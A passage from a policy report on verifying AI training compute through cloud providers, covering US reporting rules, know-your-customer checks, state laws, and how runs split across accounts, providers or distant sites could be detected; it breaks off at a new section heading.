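Some customers rent bare-metal machines instead of using a managed service like those of CoreWeave and Crusoe. They get the whole machine and control all the software on it. The provider still knows how many chips they rent and for how many hours, and it still runs the network, but Heim and colleagues rate readings from inside the chips as difficult to collect. Customers who run their own monitoring also decide how long to keep the results. NVIDIA's *Observability Stack Configuration* lists the retention period as a setting and uses 90 days in its example.

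A developer may also lease an entire data centre. If the provider owns the chips, the site's power and network readings are easier to interpret because they all reflect one customer's activity. If the developer installs its own chips, the landlord may know little more than how much electricity the site uses.

| Arrangement | Chips and hours | Network and power | Readings from the chips | Memory |
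|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes possible, but normally off limits |
| Bare metal | Yes | Yes | Difficult without the customer's help | No |
| Confidential computing | Yes | Yes | Possibly limited | No |
| Leased building, developer's own chips | No | Electricity, and perhaps outside connections | No | No |
| Developer's own data centre | No outside provider | No outside provider | No outside provider | No outside provider |

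There appears to be no public breakdown of how much frontier training took place under each arrangement in 2026. The best indirect evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests neoclouds, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. According to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), the leading AI developers rent bare-metal clusters from neoclouds and generally give the operator read-only access. Providers are therefore least likely to have chip readings for the customers most likely to cross a compute threshold, unless the contract or the law requires access.

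Many developers also combine several arrangements for getting compute. Nanos and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that rent from neoclouds. Several of them own large data centres too, so a neocloud's records would cover only part of their compute.

Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply when a company uses its own chips, so that nobody can escape them by calling the work internal. They also worry about close partnerships, such as those between Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic, because both partners profit from rapid progress and could agree to report falsely. This makes invoices between them weaker evidence. They suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers and a register of chip sales, which would help a regulator find undeclared clusters.

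### A larger market with uneven security

The proposal to regulate through providers relies partly on there being few of them. In March 2025, SemiAnalysis considered CoreWeave the only company outside the cloud giants with experience of running clusters of more than 10,000 H100 chips reliably. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) tracks 323 providers, up from 124 in October 2024, but many of these are too small for a frontier training run. A narrower list by the consultancy Gartner has 17 companies (Haranas, 2026, *AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft Top Gartner's Cloud AI Infrastructure List For 2026*), but it ranks them by execution and strategy rather than cluster size, so it doesn't show how many could host a large run either.

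A regulator might need to cover more than the 17 providers, because smaller providers can also rent out the roughly 1,000 chips that would matter at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Providers also need to secure the evidence they keep. SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026 and found that some providers separated their customers poorly, often because of outdated software or simple configuration errors (Nanos et al.). At one provider, the testers' monitoring dashboard had access to readings from every other customer, including banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. These readings showed live chip use, traffic on the links between chips, project names and the number of inference requests. SemiAnalysis notified the providers and, for every problem, either received confirmation of a fix or checked the fix itself.

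The exposed dashboard supports the claim that providers hold data useful for recognising jobs. A project name or a count of inference requests might help distinguish RL from customer service, although a developer could choose misleading names. The exposure also shows how easily a reporting scheme could leak commercial information. It would be worse for a verifier if a customer could alter its own records. Nanos and colleagues showed that weaknesses at one provider would have let a customer run code on another customer's machines, so an auditor would need to test a provider's security before relying on its logs.

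### Privacy and trade secrets

Heim and colleagues expect customers to object. Cloud contracts generally promise that the provider will not look at a customer's data without permission, except to keep the service running or when the law compels it. A duty to report on customers could weaken their trust in that promise, and a government could misuse the information it received. The paper cites a 2017 Chinese law that obliges companies to help with intelligence work when told to, and a 2022 case in which the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to open at least 42,000 accounts. Customers who feared government access might move to providers in other countries, where the verifier would see nothing.

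The main reply to privacy concerns is that the scheme would affect only a few large companies. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals and place fewer limits on information about companies. The provider would mostly use bills and technical readings, would not inspect code or data, and would report a customer only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect it of breaking the rules. Providers already have similar duties in other areas, such as reporting images of child abuse.

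This reply deals with privacy better than with trade secrets. The number of chips, the length of a run and the utilisation together show how much a developer is investing and how efficiently it trains. The provider may already know this, but a regulator does not, and neither does a rival company that wants proof of a slowdown. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, so a duty to analyse customers' jobs more closely could give them an advantage over the developers who rent from them. An auditor could limit the damage by telling the verifier only whether a customer had crossed a threshold. The claim that few companies would be affected also weakens as thresholds fall.

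Reporting on customers abroad is also difficult because the provider and the customer may be subject to conflicting laws. European judges have twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the customer's own country, which would share some of the information with the provider's government. This might work between allies, but the United States and China would each have to trust the other to pass on damaging reports about its own leading companies.

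## United States rules on cloud customers and training reports

The United States has made one serious attempt to write such reporting into law. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which directed the Commerce Department to obtain the following reports.

| Who would report | What they would report | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of powerful general-purpose models | Current and planned training, security measures, ownership of the weights, results of safety tests | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data |
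| Owners of large clusters | Existence, location and total computing power of each cluster | Peak speed of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second |
| Cloud providers | Identity of a foreign customer and the existence of its training run | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster that met the test in the row above |

The duties on developers and cluster owners were based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. For cloud providers, the order only directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations.

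Under these rules, the government would normally have received only one report on any training run. A US developer would have reported its own training, and its cloud provider would have had no duty to confirm the report. When a foreign developer rented American chips, only the provider would have reported. Officials could have roughly checked a developer's report against the cluster reports, since a cluster at the reporting threshold, running at 40% utilisation, can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in three months. This check could have exposed a developer that claimed more training than its clusters could perform, but not one that understated its training.

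The trigger for cloud reports also left a gap because it required both a large run and a large cluster. The cluster had to be capable of 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips with 16-bit numbers or 50,000 with 8-bit numbers, and the order did not specify the format. A foreign customer that performed 10^26 operations on 25,000 chips over 116 days would not have triggered a report under either format. An RL run could avoid reporting even more easily, since chips that generate rollouts at other sites would not count towards a cluster in a single data centre.

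### Quarterly reports from developers

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first sent a compulsory survey, on 26 January 2024, to companies it believed were developing such models. In September 2024 it proposed a rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would have made the reports regular. The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States.

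A company would have had to notify BIS by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October if it had conducted a run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one in the next six months. Acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations a second would have triggered the same duty. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete reply and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

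Most large runs would have appeared in a notice before they began, because developers usually plan them months ahead. But if a company had decided on a run and started it on 20 April, the run could have finished 58 days later, in mid-June, and BIS would first have heard of it on 15 July.

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Companies would have had to report on the same topics as in the order: training plans, security, test results and ownership of the weights. They would not have had to name the cloud provider or give the number of chip-hours, so an official checking a report against a provider's bill would have had to ask for both. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect a company's books and premises, so BIS had a legal basis for audits, but its proposal included no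 routine ones.

The proposed definition of training was broad enough to cover RL. It included any process by which a model learns from data, and it named reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. It left two points open that matter for an RL run:

- **Whether rollouts count.** In the earlier example of a run that learns from one rollout in four, learning accounts for about 43% of the operations. If only learning counts, the developer could perform 2.3 × 10^26 operations before reaching the threshold.
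- **Whether stages add up.** The order applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the proposed rule applied to a training run above that figure. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for RL. The model would be over the threshold, but each stage, treated as a separate run, would be under it.

### Reports from cloud providers

The proposed rule for providers, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), came out earlier, in January 2024. It combined requirements from Biden's order and one that President Donald Trump had signed in January 2021. Trump's order called for US providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could identify them. Biden's order added the reports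 on AI training.

A provider would have had 15 days to report once it knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help cyberattacks. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a provider could not safely ignore obvious signs of such training. BIS left the technical conditions for a reportable model to later rules. It also asked the public which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training one, according to a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*.

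Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, had already suggested to the Commerce Department some signs of a large training run, including a large cluster with fast internal links, little outside traffic, and a load that did not dip at night. These signs fit pretraining much better than RL, because the chips that generate outputs for RL may be spread over several sites.

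Resellers needed separate treatment because a US provider may know only the reseller, not the reseller's customers. The rule would have required foreign resellers to check their own customers and report large training runs to the US provider, which would pass the reports to Commerce. The provider would also have been responsible for its resellers' compliance and would have sent Commerce a certificate every year, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Providers and resellers would have had one year after the rule became final to set up their identity checks, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

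### What remains of the order

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. BIS had not finalised either proposal by then and does not appear to have finalised either since.

The rescission removed the immediate basis for the proposed quarterly reports, which implemented only Biden's order, although a later president could still use the Defense Production Act. The identity checks proposed in January 2024 rest on Trump's 2021 order, which the rescission left in place, so Commerce could still finalise them without the training reports. The January 2024 survey appears to be the only time the US government compelled developers to report training runs under this scheme.

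### Identifying the customer

Heim and Egan's advice to Commerce condensed their longer proposal, published that year, for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on users of AI chips. Under their scheme, the provider would use billing records to add up each customer's chip-hours and would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold would have to pass an identity check or lose access. The provider would also refuse service above the threshold to organisations on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions.

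The timing depends on how the provider converts chip-hours into operations. For the earlier customer with 50,000 chips, a provider that assumed 40% utilisation would count 10^26 operations only after 58 days, when the run was finished. A provider that assumed full speed with 8-bit numbers would reach that count after 12 days. Assuming full speed gives the provider time to act, but it also subjects many more customers to checks. Providers could avoid the problem by checking everyone who orders a very large cluster before handing it over.

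Heim and Egan would also require the names of key staff and beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer, because the name on the contract may belong to a subsidiary or shell company. The January 2024 proposal covered foreign individuals who owned at least 25% of a customer or exercised substantial control over it, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to establish which of them exercised substantial control. If the provider could not verify an identity, it would have to monitor the account more closely or shut it down.

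Heim and Egan argued that this would add little work because a new US law was about to make most companies report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. That argument is weaker now because the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States in March 2025, so a domestic shell company no longer has to report its owners.

### Industry's objections

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that the January 2024 proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm a wide range of companies, the privacy of internet users worldwide and ultimately national security. Companies responding to an earlier notice had warned of high compliance costs. Some predicted that foreign customers would switch to foreign providers, and others doubted that identity checks would stop experienced hackers.

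Cost is a much stronger objection to Commerce's proposal than to Heim and Egan's scheme. Commerce wanted providers to identify every foreign customer, even someone renting a small server for a website. Providers would have had to ask all their customers to find out which were foreign, and they told BIS that they normally collected little more than an email address and a payment method. Under Heim and Egan's scheme, providers would check only customers near a compute threshold. Heim and Egan acknowledge that banks in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, but banks have to check every customer. At 2023 cloud prices, a run of 10^26 operations cost at least $350 million. A provider earning that much from one customer can afford to find out who owns it, and fewer than a dozen organisations trained on that scale.

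Some providers might object that they already investigate customers before signing such large contracts. Heim and Egan reply that companies sometimes do only what the law strictly requires, and that a common rule would give the government consistent reports.

They take the risk of losing customers more seriously. If only the United States imposed checks, developers could rent elsewhere, and American providers could transfer overseas data centres to foreign companies outside the rule. They propose agreeing on common rules with other countries that host many data centres, such as Britain, Japan and Singapore. The United States could also threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused. That threat is strong while American companies design most of the best AI chips, but it would do little to persuade Chinese providers that use Huawei's.

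### Anonymity towards the provider and towards the regulator

A KYC check tells the provider who the customer is. The regulator learns this only if the provider must report it.

A customer is unlikely to remain fully anonymous to the provider when renting chips for a large run. Heim and Egan noted in 2023 that renting more than 512 AI chips usually required negotiation, and reaching a threshold of 10^25 operations in about two months takes thousands of chips. The provider will have dealt with someone from the customer's company, but it may not know who owns the company or whether the company is renting the chips to somebody else.

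Cloud customers in the United States are normally anonymous to the regulator, because no general rule requires providers to pass on customers' names. A reporting scheme could deliberately preserve this anonymity by having the provider verify the customer, keep the name, and report chip-hours to the regulator under a code number. A court could order the provider to disclose the name if the figures looked suspicious. Officials could often guess who was behind a number, because there are so few customers of this size. To add up a customer's total use, they would also need the customer to have the same number at every provider.

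In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Its engineers had flown in from Beijing with suitcases full of hard drives that held the training data. The company had originally signed through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its suppliers began to look more closely at who was using their chips, the data centre asked the company to sign through a Malaysian entity instead. The company set one up with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The data centre knew throughout who its real customer was, but the new paperwork made that customer harder for others to identify.

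In November, the same newspaper traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought them for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai-based AI company. Indosat knew who the customer was before the chips were installed. The arrangement appeared to be legal, because US export rules restricted the sale of such chips to China but generally allowed Chinese companies to rent them abroad.

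Neither provider would have had to report under the January 2024 proposal, because neither was an American cloud company or a reseller of one. Both clusters were also small by the standard of Biden's order. If each Malaysian server held eight H100s, the 2,400 chips would need about 120 days to perform 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, and more than three years to perform 10^26. The Jakarta chips are about two and a half times as fast and would reach 10^25 in about seven weeks. A threshold of 10^25 could have covered a run on either cluster if the law had applied to providers abroad.

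### Export rules on remote access

Since 2025, the American debate about cloud customers has mostly been about whether Chinese companies should have access to advanced chips at all. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance that a provider may need a licence before it lets a company headquartered in China train a model on these chips, if the provider knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance covers a narrow set of purposes and does not require regular reports. A provider that knows the customer's name but not the model's purpose may have no reason to apply for a licence.

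The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted chips in the same way as it controls their export. Providers would have to know which customers needed a licence, so in practice they would need to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Commerce would still not learn how large a customer's training run was unless it made reporting the size a condition of the licence.

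Heim and Egan had advised against a complete ban on Chinese customers because a provider can cut off access to rented chips at any time, whereas a government has little control over chips after they are sold. A ban would also push Chinese developers towards providers that the United States cannot observe.

### Federal bills and state laws

Three proposals in Congress would regulate developers more directly: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators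 inside AI companies. Those evaluators could be well placed to inspect compute logs, including logs of chips the developer owns, which cloud providers cannot supply.

State laws have advanced further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts later reinforcement learning toward that total, a point the BIS proposal left ambiguous. All developers of these models must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law does not require developers to publish their operation counts or have a cloud provider confirm them. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements the law to affect AI regulation in the rest of the country and abroad.

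New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If those audits cover compute, an auditor might be able to compare a developer's figures with its cloud bills.

California's SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out large clusters to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model and assess whether the customer intended to train one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the later SB 53 left those duties out.

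| Measure | Who has the main duty | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Developer and cluster owner; provider through a later rule | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| January 2024 proposal | Provider | Apparently never finalised; training reports have lost their basis |
| September 2024 proposal | Developer and cluster owner | Apparently never finalised; has lost its basis |
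| BIS guidance on training for Chinese companies | Provider | Issued in May 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Provider | Passed by the House in January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Developer | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Developer | Discussion draft |
| SB 53 (California) | Developer | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developer | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The measures for providers concern who may use the chips, and those for developers concern safety. None of them clearly replaces the combined approach that Biden's order began to build, in which providers would report training runs.

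### What a threshold of 10^26 would catch now

When Biden signed his order, its threshold of 10^26 operations was higher than the compute used to train all or nearly all existing models. Heim and Egan supported the threshold because it would exempt those models and cover the next generation. Much of that next generation, now released, falls below the threshold. According to Kaplan, this includes most of Anthropic's 2026 models, many of which took considerably fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

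Anthropic has not said which of its models are above the 10^26 threshold. In the discussion of backslashN's post, Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it and that Fable, Mythos and probably Opus 5.5 were above it. If that is right, a rule at 10^26 still covers Anthropic as a company but not several of the models it sells. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the scope of regulation.

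When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. It now recommends 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation somewhat more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals, although outsiders cannot check the comparison while other companies keep their figures secret.

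David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about 100 times below the training compute of the leading models and would impose costs on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure of 10^27 may be right for some companies, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that a frontier model can use less than a tenth of that. A revenue test like California's would also spare most small developers, but it would exempt a new company with few sales and billions in investment, which could afford a very large run.

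A fixed threshold can also include a growing number of unremarkable models while still missing an unusually efficient one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The number can grow even with lower compute needs at Anthropic, because chips keep getting cheaper and more companies can afford large runs. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time.

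Cloud providers could detect some training runs that developers would not have to report. Training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation takes about 35 million chip-hours. This is two and a half times the earlier cut-off of 14 million, above which a provider cannot rule out a run of 10^26 operations. The provider would flag the customer, and the regulator could then ask what the customer had trained. If the law applied only above 10^26 operations, the customer could truthfully answer that it had nothing to report.

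Even a threshold of 10^25 would miss some strong models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro came close to Claude Opus 5 in Xiaomi's own comparison, but by the earlier estimates its training compute is below 10^25, including the RL stage.

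## Linking jobs split across accounts and providers

A developer could divide a large run among several accounts or providers so that no part reaches a compute threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring. The term comes from banking, where people split large payments to keep each one below the amount that banks must report.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could use measurements they mostly collect already to detect training runs split across accounts and providers. They support this claim with a case-by-case argument and report no experiments.

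### Five assumptions

The argument depends on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run.
2. Providers can record each job's chips, duration, network traffic and chip activity without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers know who their customers are through KYC checks.
4. Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using customer identifiers in place of legal names.
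5. A developer wants its new model within about 18 months.

The assumption about providers is weaker than it looks because it concerns only companies that can host a whole frontier run. A company that hosts one part of a run can be much smaller, and SemiAnalysis tracks 323 providers. Seferis and Fist consider the shared reports the hardest to arrange, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure.

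Seferis and Fist base their standard for success on the 18-month assumption. They would be satisfied if a developer that stayed below the limits needed three years or more to train a model, even though secret training would still be possible, because the rest of the field would have moved on by then. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, after three years a competitor could match the slow developer's model with about 4% of the operations. Because algorithms keep improving, Seferis and Fist also want experts to review the limits regularly.

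### How the method works

In this method, the provider first classifies each job. If the customer declares that a job is training, the provider labels it "training". Otherwise the provider checks the job's total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines against a limit for each. A job that reaches all three limits is "training", a job that reaches one or two is "potentially training", and a job below all three is "non-training". For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations at this stage, so that the records include parts as small as 1% of a reportable run.

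In the next stage, a program adds up the compute used by each customer's possible training jobs. It calculates totals for jobs that ran one after another, jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and combinations of the two. An inspector examines the customer if any total reaches the legal threshold or if the combined speed reaches a limit.

A developer might also try to disguise training as another kind of job. Seferis and Fist reply that fake activity can only add to what a provider measures, and cannot reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that the training needs. This is convincing for operations but less so for bandwidth, because developers keep finding ways to train with less of it.

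Suppose a developer trains a model in three successive jobs at three providers, with each job using 20,000 chips for 58 days. At 40% utilisation and a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second per chip, each job takes 4 × 10^25 operations. No single job reaches 10^26, but each is well above 10^24, so all three appear in the shared reports. Together they total 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the method flags the customer. It could do this before the third job begins, because it also counts jobs that a customer has booked but not started.

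Two details would need fixing before anyone could use the method. Seferis and Fist define the program's input as only current and future jobs, so the first job would drop out of the total when it finished unless the providers kept it on the list. They also have the program use "theoretical" operations without stating a utilisation. If providers counted at peak speed, each of the three jobs would come to 10^26 operations, and the first alone would trigger an inspection.

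### The speed limit and ordinary customers

Seferis and Fist give no figure for the speed limit, but they say how to set it: a developer below the limit should need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. Three years is about 95 million seconds, so for 10^26 operations the limit is:

10^26 operations ÷ 95 million seconds ≈ 10^18 operations a second

About 1,000 current chips can reach the limit at peak speed, or about 2,600 at 40% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 chips cost about $18 million a year, which many companies with no frontier model can afford. A busy chatbot service or a drug-discovery company could exceed the limit without training anything large.

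A limit this low also removes much of the need to add up operations across jobs. If successive jobs reach 10^26 operations within three years, their average speed is above the limit, so at least one of them must be above it. In the example, each job runs at 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so the method would flag the first one without information from the other providers. Adding up still matters for parallel jobs, because their combined speed can exceed the limit even if each job stays below it.

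A limit of 1,000 chips per customer would cause many false alarms. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, enough for more than 15,000 customers with 1,000 chips each. The real number of such customers would be much lower, because large companies hold many of the chips in far bigger blocks. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms, arguing that only a few companies can finance frontier training, but their limit would apply to customers with a fiftieth of the 50,000 chips in the earlier example of a frontier run. For a threshold of 10^25 operations, the same rule gives a limit of about 100 chips.

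A verifier could instead set the limit at 10^19 operations a second, which is fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in about four months. Far fewer customers would exceed this limit, since doing so takes 10,000 chips at peak speed. But each of the three jobs in the example would stay under it, and the verifier could detect the run only by adding them together. A verifier therefore has to choose between inspecting many innocent customers and depending on providers to pool their records.

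### Pooling reports between providers

Egan and Heim (2023) wrote in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, an early proposal for KYC checks, that a compute threshold would require providers to work with one another and with the government to limit evasion.

In their later advice to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method for comparing two lists. Each provider enters its customer list in scrambled form, and the providers learn only which customers appear on both lists. A provider could then find out that a customer close to the threshold was also using a lot of compute elsewhere.

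The design would miss the example above if it used the warning levels that Heim and Egan proposed, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Each of the three jobs is at 40% of the threshold, so no provider would have a reason to start a comparison. The 1% limit that Seferis and Fist suggest solves this but puts many more customers on the lists, because about 500 chips running for two months at 40% utilisation would perform 10^24 operations.

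Competing companies that exchange information about their customers may also break antitrust law. Heim and Egan would reduce that risk by having information flow only from the companies to the government. They also want the Commerce Department to collect regional totals of compute use every six months, including use below the threshold. A sudden rise in one country could suggest that developers there were splitting their runs, although it would not identify them.

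Whichever method the providers use, they have to recognise when two accounts belong to the same customer. The Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia signed first through a Singaporean subsidiary and then through a Malaysian company, so comparing names would have made it look like two customers. The identifier would have to refer to the ultimate owner, and each provider would have to correctly determine who that is.

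### Pretraining across distant sites

The method links parallel jobs by the data they exchange. Seferis and Fist admit that it would fail if developers could train a frontier model in parts that exchange almost no data. They thought this unlikely because the experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, covered models of up to a billion parameters on four servers with eight chips each. Developers have since done this kind of training at a much larger scale.

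Most of this work builds on a technique called DiLoCo. In ordinary pretraining, all the chips combine their results after every batch. With DiLoCo, each site has its own copy of the model and trains it separately for many steps. The sites then combine the changes to their copies into one update and continue training from there. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut the traffic by a factor of 500 with a small loss in performance. The loss grows with the number of sites, and going from one to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute.

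*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run in the open. Volunteers around the world trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and exchanged updates every 30 steps through ordinary cloud storage. Participants sent only the largest changes, heavily compressed, which by the report's figures reduced each update from 288 gigabytes to about 2. The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on almost twice as many tokens.

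Seferis and Fist argue that traffic would remain large and easy to detect even after a thousandfold reduction. Exchanging updates every 30 steps and compressing each one by a factor of 146 cuts traffic more than 4,000-fold. Each participant would still have uploaded about 7 terabytes over 110,000 steps, but many ordinary cloud customers move that much data.

Adding up compute by customer would not have linked the participants either, because they were separate people and companies. The project ran openly, anyone could join, and it used only about a twentieth of a 10^25-operation threshold. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. Their compute was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers will gather enough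 chips to catch up this decade. The fastest network it found, which belongs to the group behind Covenant-72B, ran at 9 × 10^17 operations per second. At that speed, 10^25 operations would take about four months and 10^26 about three and a half years.

Large companies have different reasons to spread training across sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from runs in which one company links several of its own data centres. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build larger single sites first.

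Reliability is another reason to split a training run. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a technique that divides the chips into groups that never wait for one another, so a fault in one group does not stop the rest. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, the share of time spent on useful work rose from 40% with one group to 80% with eight. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the technique was used to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. One company owns all the parts of such a run, so an outsider with access to its records can easily add them up.

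*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers the risk that developers could use distributed training for frontier-scale runs on scattered hardware that falls outside registration rules. No public distributed run has come close to that scale.

### Reinforcement learning across distant sites

RL is easier to spread out than pretraining because the chips generating rollouts do not need one another's results. In an early demonstration, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2*, contributors around the world generated rollouts for a 32-billion-parameter model over two weeks in 2025 while a central cluster did the learning. Generation took more than four times as many operations as learning. Each new version of the weights was 62 gigabytes and took an average of 14 minutes to reach the contributors, but the learning chips were rarely idle during these transfers because the run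 was asynchronous.

More recent systems send much less. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, found that a single RL step changes only 1% to 3% of a model's weights at the precision used by the chips that generate the model's outputs. Sending only the changes cut each update of an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 gigabytes to about 0.2 gigabytes. They trained models across up to four regions and came within 9% of the speed of a single well-connected data centre. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a more than hundredfold reduction in the data sent by a live system on the public internet.

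Cursor has used the same idea in a commercial product. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on a coding model with about a trillion parameters, using AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Fireworks AI generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every step, Cursor's learning cluster uploaded the changed weights, a few gigabytes, to cloud storage, and each generating cluster downloaded them, so the clusters needed no direct connection to one another. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think* gives a higher average, 20 gigabytes per update, for a sample setup in which the full model is about a terabyte.

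| Run | Training | Parameters | Where it ran | Data per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidin and colleagues | Pretraining | 72 billion | Volunteers' machines worldwide | About 2 GB from each participant, every 30 steps |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, regional trial | Pretraining | 12 billion | Four US regions | – |
| *INTELLECT-2* | RL | 32 billion | Central cluster and contributors worldwide | 62 GB |
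| Ruan and colleagues, 8B model | RL | 8 billion | Up to four regions | About 0.2 GB |
| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | RL | About 1 trillion | Three regions for AI chips | A handful of GB |

Cost and availability are enough to explain these arrangements. Ruan and colleagues found that 16 chips from two providers could be rented by the hour for $26 to $27, while a tightly linked cluster cost $32 to $38 an hour and required a commitment of a day to a week. A verifier therefore can't treat the use of several providers as a sign that a developer is hiding something.

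### Applying the method to reinforcement learning

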